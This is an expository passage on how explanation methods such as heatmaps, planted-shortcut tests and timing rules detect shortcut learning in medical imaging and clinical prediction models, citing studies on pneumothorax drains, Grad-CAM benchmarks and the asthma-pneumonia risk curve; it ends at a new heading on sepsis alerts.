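In pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often remove it through a tube called a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detects pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. After labelling the drains in the test images, the team found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Of all the pneumothorax cases, 80% had a drain. (If all three figures used the same comparison images, the overall AUC should be about 0.91, so the calculations probably differed in some way.)

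The network was therefore least accurate for the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Someone with a drain is already receiving treatment, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The anatomical rule does not catch this error, because a heatmap centred on a drain looks right. Testing at other hospitals may not reveal it either, since drains are a common treatment everywhere. Zech and colleagues had warned that a network with this shortcut might perform well at other hospitals and still miss patients who arrive in an emergency department without a drain.

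Cases with drains might be easier for other reasons, such as the amount of air, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network relies on drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence from a known gap in accuracy between men and women, who also differ in how often they have drains. After the researchers balanced the data by drains, the gap between the sexes was no longer statistically significant, and they attribute a large part of it to the shortcut. Erasing the drains from X-rays and rerunning the network would test this more directly.

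Finding this fault required separate results for patients with and without drains, but most image collections do not record drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which uses drains to test a way of correcting shortcuts, had to train a second network to find them in a large public collection. That network's AUC was only 0.84 on 60 test images, so the researchers kept only its most confident labels.

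Grouping images automatically can help when nobody suspects a particular object. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 84% of images in a cluster with few errors and in 17% of images in a cluster with many errors. A person still had to inspect the clusters to see what distinguished them.

### How well heatmaps locate disease

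A heatmap in the wrong place would be strong evidence against a network if the heatmaps of good networks were nearly always in the right place. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays to provide the reference, and three others marked the same images to show how closely experts agree. The main measure was *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover:

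$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Identical outlines score 1. A heatmap region that contains a whole lesion but is five times its size scores 0.2. The second measure, the hit rate, is the share of images in which the brightest point of the heatmap falls inside the reference outline, which is an easier standard to meet.

The best method overall was Grad-CAM, a class activation map that takes its weights from the gradient of the network's output. Even when the network had correctly detected a finding, Grad-CAM's average overlap with the reference was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists', and it generally did badly on small or irregular shapes. On two findings, its overlap was higher than the radiologists'. The radiologists' best average overlap was only 0.72,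 so part of any mismatch comes from disagreement about where a disease ends.

The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show that a network can detect an object accurately while its heatmaps often miss it. The network detected these devices with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on a device in only 36% of images. Grad-CAM may have misplaced the evidence, or the network may have recognised patients with devices partly by other signs, such as the posture of someone too ill to stand.

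Saporta and colleagues accept that they cannot separate these possibilities from their results. They suspect coarse resolution is partly the cause. A Grad-CAM map has only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 140 by 140 pixels of a typical X-ray. That is probably too coarse to distinguish a chest drain from the air beside it.

Three-dimensional scans make the problem worse, because a heatmap also has to highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) compared a conventional 3D network with a new transformer. They explained the conventional network with Grad-CAM and the transformer with its attention weights, which determine how much each slice and patch contributes to later calculations. A radiologist judged 50 maps per network for each type of scan, without knowing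 which network had produced each map.

| Scan and network | AUC | Maps on the right slice | Maps on the lesion's core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI, conventional | 0.91 | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Breast MRI, transformer | 0.94 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT, conventional | 0.92 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Chest CT, transformer | 0.95 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI, conventional | 0.69 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
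| Knee MRI, transformer | 0.85 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

In total, 37 of the conventional network's 150 maps highlighted the right slice, and none highlighted the core of the lesion. The knee results are less surprising than the others because the network was not very accurate on knee scans. On breast and chest scans, it was almost as accurate as the transformer, but its maps were far worse. The comparison changed both the network and the explanation method, so it is unclear which caused the difference. The comparison also depends on one radiologist's judgement.

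Other recent results vary widely. *CLARiTy* (2025) describes a network designed to locate disease on chest X-rays. For nodules, its success rate at an IoU of at least 0.5 was 15% to 23%, depending on image resolution, while none of the earlier methods exceeded 1.3%. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports an average IoU of 0.72 for Grad-CAM on lung tumours and a hit rate of 0.91. *Transformer-Driven Explainable Deep Learning with Quantitative Attribution Validation for Liver Tumor Detection* (Nasir, Alshaya and colleagues, 2026) also reports an IoU of about 0.72. These studies used different organs, scans and lesion sizes, so the figures do not rank the methods, but they do show that poor localisation is not inevitable.

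Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good result. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* (2025) reports an average IoU of 0.08 with expert outlines of tumours and calls this "partial but clinically relevant localization". It also presents its example heatmaps as compelling evidence that the network has learned real signs of disease. An overlap this small cannot support that conclusion, but it does not refute it either, because a coarse map of a small tumour can have a low IoU even when it is centred correctly.

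A check against the whole lung is easier to pass but harder to interpret. For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps of correct predictions and judged that 93 lay at least partly on the lungs or chest. This standard is loose because a chest X-ray shows little else. Artefacts had visibly influenced nine of the maps. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the IoU between the heatmap and hand-drawn outlines of the lungs. But this measure penalises precise heatmaps. If pneumonia occupies a tenth of the lungs, a heatmap that matches it exactly scores only 0.1.

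### What a misplaced heatmap proves

One misplaced heatmap is weak evidence that a network predicts for the wrong reasons when misplaced heatmaps are common. Suppose that heatmaps miss the disease in 90% of networks that predict for the wrong reasons and in 70% of those that predict for the right ones. If 20% of all networks predict for the wrong reasons, a misplaced heatmap raises the probability that a given network does so from 20% to only 24%. These rates are invented, and measuring real ones requires images with planted shortcuts.

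Heatmaps that repeatedly highlight the same irrelevant object are much stronger evidence. Low resolution can blur a lesion or shift its apparent position, but it does not explain why bright spots keep appearing on the letter that marks a patient's left side. The Covid-19 heatmaps showed this kind of pattern and were more detailed than Grad-CAM's. Researchers still needed the marker swaps to show that the networks' predictions depended on the highlighted features.

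A heatmap in the right place is also weak evidence, and even weaker if developers trained the network to match a mask. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* (2026) cautions that an anatomically plausible map does not show that a network relies on clinically meaningful features. Normal anatomy or an image artefact that happens to correlate with the diagnosis could produce the same map.

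Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, review research from 2023 to 2025. They recommend that developers go beyond accuracy and heatmaps and show that a network is robust across hospitals and equipment, and that doctors can check its output against medical guidelines. They cite a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres, in which networks trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol had an AUC 0.05 lower on average when tested on scans from other manufacturers or protocols.

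Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that summarises a collection of X-rays and selects images for a person to review. Such an audit might have caught the inverted emergency images at Mount Sinai. It would be less likely to flag chest drains, which are a normal part of treatment, so a pneumothorax detector would still need separate testing on patients without drains.

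## Images with planted shortcuts

Planted shortcuts let researchers measure how often an explanation method detects wrong reasons and how often it raises false alarms. Researchers usually add a mark to the training images of one class and train other networks without the mark for comparison.

### Making a network rely on a mark

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the researchers planted shortcuts only in images of children who had not reached puberty.

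A network may ignore a mark, so the team tested each network. They added the mark to unmarked images that the network had assigned to other classes. The score was the share of these images that the network then assigned to the marked class. A network that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and one that scored below 0.1 for every mark and class counted as clean. This test is an intervention, so it works even if every explanation method is unfaithful. It leaves out networks that rely on a mark only partly, and natural shortcuts may often produce such networks.

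The team examined three kinds of explanation:

- **Attribution.** They used the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image) and guided backpropagation (which traces the output back through the network but drops negative signals).
- **Concept activation.** The user supplies example images of a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag. A method called TCAV then measures how strongly a class score depends on that concept.
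- **Influential training images.** Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the network's error for a given test image.

### When the examiner knows the mark

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. As a rough guide, they regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of similarity scores across the four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

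| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on marked images, and an ideal map showing only the mark | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, both on marked images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, both on unmarked images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

Heatmaps therefore revealed the tag reasonably well when the examiner looked at tagged images. They failed to reveal the blur, but how badly is uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison. Similarly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but not the blur.

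A heatmap can't easily show that a model relies on a blurred background. The blur is an absence of sharp detail over a large area, and highlighting that area doesn't show which of its features matters.

A visible mark can also be hard for explanation methods to find because of its shape. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0 and 100% of the positive images, then measured how much of the mark fell within the top 10% of pixels by attribution. SHAP did very well on the tag but poorly on the lines, probably because it scores blocks of neighbouring pixels together, and one block can cover a small tag but not a long line. Only Attri-Net, a classifier designed to base its diagnosis on maps that people can inspect, showed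 the lines clearly. Gradient-based methods did poorly.

Both studies gave the explanation methods favourable conditions. The researchers knew where the mark was, and they chose images that contained it.

### Highlighting a mark that the network ignores

Adebayo and colleagues also gave marked images to clean networks and compared the heatmaps with the ideal map for a shortcut network. On dog photographs with a tag, the plain gradient's average similarity to the ideal map was 0.76 for clean networks and 0.71 for shortcut networks, so any threshold that flagged the average shortcut network would also have flagged the average clean one. The other three methods scored higher for shortcut networks, but only by 0.02 to 0.07.

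Some of the attribution to the tag could be faithful. The test for a clean network counts only images whose predicted class changes, so a tag could still shift the network's probabilities a little. But guided backpropagation produced similar heatmaps under almost all conditions, including a similarity of 0.75 between shortcut and clean networks on unmarked hand X-rays. It apparently shows mostly sharp edges, and a printed tag has many. This would explain why it found known tags best but was also the most prone to false alarms on hand and knee X-rays.

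Sun and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation highlighted marks about equally whether or not the training data contained them. But their measure is less suited to detecting false alarms, because they evaluated only images whose prediction changed when they added or removed the mark. If they also applied this rule to the networks trained without the marks, the mark did affect those predictions, and highlighting it was correct.

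The images used for the check can also cause false alarms, as Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed with skin-cancer images in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a network on images without their planted mark, the outline of a microscope lens, then examined it with images in which the mark appeared mainly on melanomas. A linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the mark, and this share rose with the correlation between the mark and melanoma. The network had to represent melanoma to perform its task, so the probe could partly predict the mark from that representation.

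ICON, the team's own method, considers all the listed concepts and the diagnosis together, dividing the variation in a layer's activations into a share explained by each and a share explained by none. It gave the mark less than 1% in the last two layers of the clean network. In networks trained with the mark on up to 90% of melanomas, the mark's share of the importance ICON assigned to the listed concepts and diagnoses rose to 43%. When two concepts explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the stronger one. This prevents many false alarms, but it could hide a weaker shortcut that the network uses.

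### When nobody suspects a particular shortcut

A developer checking a new model doesn't usually know what to look for, and may not have any images that contain the mark. The last row of the first table covers this case. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity on unmarked hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the shortcut network's heatmaps differed from the clean network's. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods fail to reveal unknown tags and stripes. The similarity scores alone aren't enough to judge this conclusion, because two clean networks trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much. A developer also has no clean version of the network to compare with.

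The other methods also depend on the user already suspecting the shortcut. TCAV scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not differ significantly between shortcut and clean networks, so a user who never tested the tag would get no warning. The team also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Influence functions ranked other tagged images highly, but only when the user asked about a tagged image. A user who looked only at the classes of the influential images might have gained confidence in a shortcut network, because more of its influential images belonged to the correct class.

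The team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The team warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
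| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the shortcut classifier. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the clean classifier at 4, but a 3 is neutral, and a developer who felt neutral might well release the model. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated the shortcut classifier below neutral.

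Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence that people fail to see. They used simple pictures of shapes and planted a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image. For each mark, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones. They then trained another network to tell the two groups apart, using explanations from 70 networks in each group, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 in each, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

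| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

For the three-dimensional shapes, the shortcut networks could be identified from their heatmaps at least 98% of the time. This was true even for unmarked images from unaffected classes, where Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the shortcut.

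This doesn't contradict the user study, because it concerns whether the explanations contain the information, not whether a person can use it. The shortcut was also unknown only in a weaker sense, since the network that analyzed the explanations was trained on 70 examples of networks with exactly that shortcut. No developer has such examples for a shortcut that nobody suspects. Even with them, an accuracy of 80% may not be enough. If the error rate is the same for models with and without the shortcut, and 20% of all models have it, a flagged model has only a 50% chance of having it.

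Another approach is to check whether a network gives too little attention to legitimate evidence. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports an experiment that added a coloured block, different for each class, to between 0 and 100% of the training photographs. As networks relied more on the block, the attribution to real concepts fell along with their accuracy on unmarked photographs (correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets). An examiner could notice such a fall without knowing about the block, but would need some idea of how much attribution a sound network gives to real concepts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that a practical audit should work without shortcuts being annotated in advance and should examine whole datasets, not just individual images.

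### Measured rates in a current model

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, measured their method's detection and false-alarm rates without specifying which mark it should look for. Their classifiers used Gemma 3, a Google model that accepts both images and text. One classified chest X-rays with their reports as normal or abnormal, and a hospital marker planted on 6% of the X-rays indicated "abnormal". Another classified handwritten digits that came with text records. A corner mark revealed the digit in 2% of cases, and a line of text revealed it in 2%.

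The method searches for realistic edits to the image and text that change the prediction. It then measures the log-odds of the original prediction, $v$, for four combinations: both originals ($v_{IT}$), only the original image ($v_I$), only the original text ($v_T$) and neither ($v_0$). The contributions of the image, the text and their interaction are

$$\Phi_I=v_I-v_0,\qquad \Phi_T=v_T-v_0,\qquad \Phi_{IT}=v_{IT}-v_I-v_T+v_0$$

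Suppose the four values are 4, 3, −2 and −3. The image then contributes 6, the text 1 and the interaction 0, so the prediction depends mostly on the image. The method flags such a prediction if the classifier doesn't usually depend this much on the image. For chest predictions, the report normally accounted for 72% of the attribution, but with the marker the image accounted for 78%.

| Predictions flagged | Strict threshold (0.05) | Middle threshold (0.10) | Loose threshold (0.20) |
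|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with the marker | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| X-rays without it | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Digits with the corner mark | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits with the text shortcut | 62% | 74% | 81% |
| Digits with neither | 0% | 0% | 4% |

These rates apply to single predictions, not whole models, and come from small samples of at most 10 chest cases or 15 digits per group. Zero false alarms in 10 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Hasić and colleagues also kept only the marked cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut against other evidence.

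Some older methods did much worse on the chest data. Input times gradient had an AUC of 0.46, no better than guessing, and a form of SHAP had 0.66. The new method detected the marker with an AUC of 1.00, as did another method that also separates image, text and interaction. A third method, which searches for the visual evidence behind a prediction, reached 0.995 on the chest data but only 0.81 on the digits, where the other two reached about 0.99. The new method's edits also helped to locate the marker, with an overlap (IoU) of 0.84, compared with at most 0.15 for the other methods.

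The method can detect an unsuspected shortcut if the shortcut is rare and changes the balance between image and text. As Hasić and colleagues acknowledge, a marker on most X-rays would make reliance on the image look normal. The method could not detect shortcuts this way in a classifier that receives only images, because it has no such balance.

### Setting the weights by hand

Even if adding a tag changes a network's answer, the network may be using only one letter of the tag. A faithful heatmap would then highlight only that letter and score lower for missing the rest. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge of the picture, although its designers had meant the objects in the centre to matter too.

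To avoid this problem, the team set the weights of a network by hand, as chemists have done for molecules. The network counts the pixels of several known colours and reports the most common one. For a colour with red, green and blue values $(R,G,B)$, it computes

$$C(r,g,b)=\max\big(0,\;I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the pixel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise. For orange, $(255,127,0)$, an exact match gives $3-2=1$. A pixel with values $(255,127,10)$ matches only twice and gives 0. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters, and all of them matter equally.

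Integrated gradients failed the team's test when the baseline was black, the usual choice, but passed when it was the dark grey of the picture's background. Background pixels differ from a black baseline, so they can receive credit too. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the right pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong.

The hand-set network also shows how an intervention can mislead. A common way to compare attribution methods is to insert pixels in order of importance and watch the output. In the basic version of the network, this test's ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking. Zhang and colleagues then made the network respond unpredictably to colours outside its design, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar images, and the correlation fell to 0.02. The network is still much simpler than a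 trained one, so a method that works on it could fail on other networks.

### How planted shortcuts differ from natural ones

Planted marks are usually strong, and an edge or a fixed position separates each one from the real evidence. Natural shortcuts can be weaker and more numerous, and can overlap with the evidence, as with the Covid-19 detectors. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds directly in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

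The artificial images contained one or two crosses, and the position of a box in one of the bottom corners showed how many. The box's position was reversed in the test images, so a network that relied on it got every answer wrong. The team used several training methods to discourage networks from using anything outside the crosses. Networks whose heatmaps overlapped more with the crosses did better on the test.

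They then planted a correlation in real X-rays without drawing anything on them. In one experiment, 90% of the healthy patients in training came from one hospital collection and most of the patients with enlarged hearts came from another. In the other experiment, pneumonia was correlated with one direction of the X-ray beam. They reversed both correlations in the test data. The table gives test AUCs and the overlap (IoU) between integrated gradients and the area that should matter.

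| Training | Hospital cue: AUC | Hospital cue: overlap | Beam cue: AUC | Beam cue: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the area shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Penalty if shuffling changes the activations | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the area | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

For the beam cue, the network with the highest AUC had the lowest overlap. Viviano and colleagues found no positive relationship between overlap and AUC across all their networks in the real X-rays, probably because both cues extend into the area that should matter, as the inverted colours at Mount Sinai did. The pneumonia result is weaker evidence than it seems. Even a network trained without the beam correlation had an overlap of only 0.10, so using the right parts of the image could do little to raise the overlap score.

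Interventions have the same difficulty with natural cues. *HullProbe* (2026) tests ship classifiers by recolouring the hull and counting how many correct predictions change. With planted colour shortcuts, the more predictions changed, the lower the accuracy on the ships for which the shortcut was most misleading (a correlation of −0.97). *HullProbe* warns that the count is still not a ground truth for natural images, "where cues are messier than planted ones".

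Some natural shortcuts affect the whole image, so there is no separate part to recolour or remove. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans, and it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON indicated that the network relied mainly on the person's sex, which affects the whole scan. When the team retrained the network on a subset in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%. The smaller training set could explain part of the drop.

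## Time series in which causes must precede effects

Each entry in a time series has a timestamp, unlike the parts of a brain scan or chest X-ray, so an analyst can compare a model's attributions with the order of events. Causes precede effects in every field, so this law applies far more widely than the outline of a lung or a binding rule. However, it rules out fewer explanations than it seems to, because much of what precedes an outcome does not cause it.

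### Three timing rules

The simplest rule is that a model may not use anything recorded after the outcome. For a forecast, the limit is the moment $t$ at which the model makes its prediction $\hat y_t$. Any input $x_s$ from a later time $s$ must have no effect:

$$\frac{\partial \hat y_t}{\partial x_s}=0\quad\text{for } s>t$$

A model that receives only past data satisfies this rule by construction. Later values aren't among its inputs, so its prediction can't depend on them, whether it has learned physiology or the hospital's staffing rota. Passing is therefore no evidence about the model's reasons. (The training of a PINN is different, because it fits all times together.)

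The rule can still expose mistakes in data preparation. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 11:00. If the database lists the result under 8:00, a model predicting at 9:00 receives a number that nobody had yet. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, also mention discharge codes and notes that staff write later. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes a case that the rule would miss, in which a model predicts death as staff disconnect a ventilator. The model needs no future data, but the family has already decided to end treatment.

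A stricter rule requires a minimum delay $\delta$ between cause and effect, so causes that occur after $t-\delta$ must also have no effect at time $t$. Yang and colleagues note that creatinine, a waste product in the blood, can rise hours to days after the kidneys begin to filter less. A drug dose from ten minutes ago therefore can't explain a high creatinine reading now. A model could still use the dose to predict the reading if doctors give the drug mainly to patients who are already ill. The rule applies only to causes, because a sign such as a falling barometer can help predict a storm at any lead time without causing it.

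Other laws fix the order of several events. In a normal heartbeat, the upper chambers contract before the lower ones. In a hospital, a doctor orders a test before the laboratory reports its result.

### Delays in rivers, flights and heartbeats

Suppose rain on distant hills takes at least two days to reach a river gauge, and the flow $Q$ depends on daily rainfall $R$ as follows:

$$Q_t=0.6\,R_{t-2}+0.3\,R_{t-3}+0.1\,R_{t-4}$$

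Storms often last several days, so a network that wrongly relied on yesterday's rain could still forecast well. Its attributions would reveal the error. An analyst could confirm it by giving the network a rainfall series in which only yesterday was wet and checking whether today's predicted flow rises, which it should not.

Snow makes the delay longer and less regular. January snow may not reach the gauge until April, and the date depends on the temperature. An analyst who expected precipitation to affect flow only within a week would wrongly fault a network that had correctly learned how snow stores water. A better test would be to raise the January temperatures in the input. The January precipitation would then fall as rain instead of snow, so it should affect the predicted January flow more and the April flow less.

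Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, compared attributions with a timing rule of their own making. They generated long sequences in which only the first three values determined the class, and trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. It classified 98.94% of sequences correctly. They then scored the inputs with integrated gradients and with a method based on intervention, which sets input $x_i$ to a value $\alpha$ and averages the output $y$ over the other inputs:

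$$\text{score}_i(\alpha)=\mathbb E\big[y\mid do(x_i=\alpha)\big]-\text{baseline}_i$$

The baseline is the average of the first term over all values of $\alpha$.

| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention-based score | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| Predictions changed by replacing the value with noise, per million | 1,956 | 9 | 0 |

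Both methods gave every later value a score of zero, as the rule requires. However, the maps show only positive scores, so a value shown as zero may have a negative score. An analyst who expected all three early values to matter would have wrongly reported a problem with the third, because the network did not need it.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients wrongly credited the third value. But the formula gives zero to any input that never affects a function's output, so the third value must affect the output somewhere on the path from the baseline to the real sequence. Replacing it with noise left the average error unchanged to five decimal places, so the effect probably occurs only in the artificial sequences along that path. The intervention-based scores are not clearly better, since they rank the second value highest, and replacing that value changed only nine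 predictions.

The team also applied their method to a network that predicts the course of an aircraft. Each output becomes the network's next input, so they reran the rest of the flight after every intervention. On one flight, the pilot could not brake in time on a slippery runway. The scores showed strong effects on the sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown from the aircraft's movements up to seven seconds earlier. The scores for a normal flight showed no such pattern. The researchers say this strongly agrees with the flight data report. However, the evidence is a visual comparison of two flights, and the network receives only past data, so the scores could hardly have attributed the acceleration to later movements.

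An electrocardiogram (ECG) allows a more specific check. Each normal heartbeat produces a small bump, the P wave, as the upper chambers contract, then a tall spike as the lower chambers contract. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers quiver, so the P wave is missing and the beats are irregular. One might expect a good network's attributions to highlight the gap before each spike, where the P wave would normally appear.

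Some attribution formulas can't attribute a prediction to a missing P wave. If the signal is zero in the gap where the wave should be, input times gradient is also zero there, and so are integrated gradients with a flat line as the baseline. The same problem arises when a molecule fails to bind because it lacks a ring. A normal heartbeat would be a better baseline for integrated gradients. If its P wave is 0.15 millivolts high, the gap differs from the baseline by −0.15 millivolts. With an average gradient of −4 per millivolt, the gap contributes 0.6 towards atrial fibrillation.

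An analyst could check such a score by adding a P wave before every spike and seeing whether the predicted probability of fibrillation falls. If it doesn't, the network may be relying only on the irregular rhythm. Doctors also use that sign, so the result would not show that the network relies on the wrong evidence.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known conflict between a medical model and physiology does not violate any rule about timing. It comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), in which Caruana, Lou and colleagues predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Their data recorded 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died.

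Their model adds up separate curves:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death. Each $f_j$ depends on one input, and the model also uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. Plotting these functions shows exactly what each input contributes, which removes the usual doubt about whether an attribution is faithful. The model also had a slightly higher AUC (0.857) than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843).

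One curve showed a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, the wrong sign described earlier. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and this better care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it, compared with 11% of other patients. If nearly all asthma patients receive intensive care, a model that predicts a 5% risk for them is accurate. The 4,352 patients in the test set had received the same care, so testing on them could not reveal a problem. But if a hospital used the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, asthma patients would lose the care that had kept their risk low, and 20% of them would die.

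The timing rules can't catch this, because asthma precedes pneumonia by years. The treatment came between the input and the outcome, and none of the 46 inputs recorded it. The researchers therefore noticed the problem from the sign, but to explain it they needed to know how hospitals treated asthma patients. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care, but say this needs investigation.

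They could repair the asthma curve by setting it to zero or redrawing it. Setting it to zero removes the wrong sign but doesn't give the right risk, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Retraining without the asthma input might not be enough either, since wheezing is another input and could take its place.

A project in the 1990s had faced the same problem with neural networks. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. A simpler, rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, so they assumed the networks had too. They could have corrected that pattern, but they had no way to find others like it.

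### What a test order reveals

The curve for blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, shows how a doctor's judgement can influence a model. Most patients had a value of zero, which meant nobody had measured it or staff assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors typically don't order the test for patients who appear healthy.

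The hour of a test can be informative too. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples early in the morning, so a sample at 3 a.m. may mean that someone is worried about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how such processes affect the predictive value of 272 common laboratory tests, using records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day when doctors order a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. For example, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, report that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts are, on average, more likely to survive three years than patients with normal counts from unusual hours.

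Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model can predict hospital outcomes without any measurements of the patient's body. They used 42.9 million hospital stays and trained neural networks on demographic data, admission details and the first day's billing records, which list blood tests but not their results. The AUC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a stay of at least a week and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. A published model that used full medical records had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77.

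The comparison is rough, because the published model came from two other hospitals. Demographic and admission details also supplied much of the accuracy, so not all of it reflects doctors' suspicions. Still, a model with similar accuracy could get much of its information from what doctors do. Such a model might keep predicting a high risk after a test comes back normal, because it responds to the fact that the test was ordered and not to the result.

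Removing the orders doesn't fully solve the problem, since the pattern of missing values can carry the same information. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a study of patients at a university hospital, filled in missing laboratory values before making predictions. It notes that the model still had partial access to the measurement pattern, and it measures the pattern's contribution in separate control analyses.

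### Sepsis alerts before and after treatment begins

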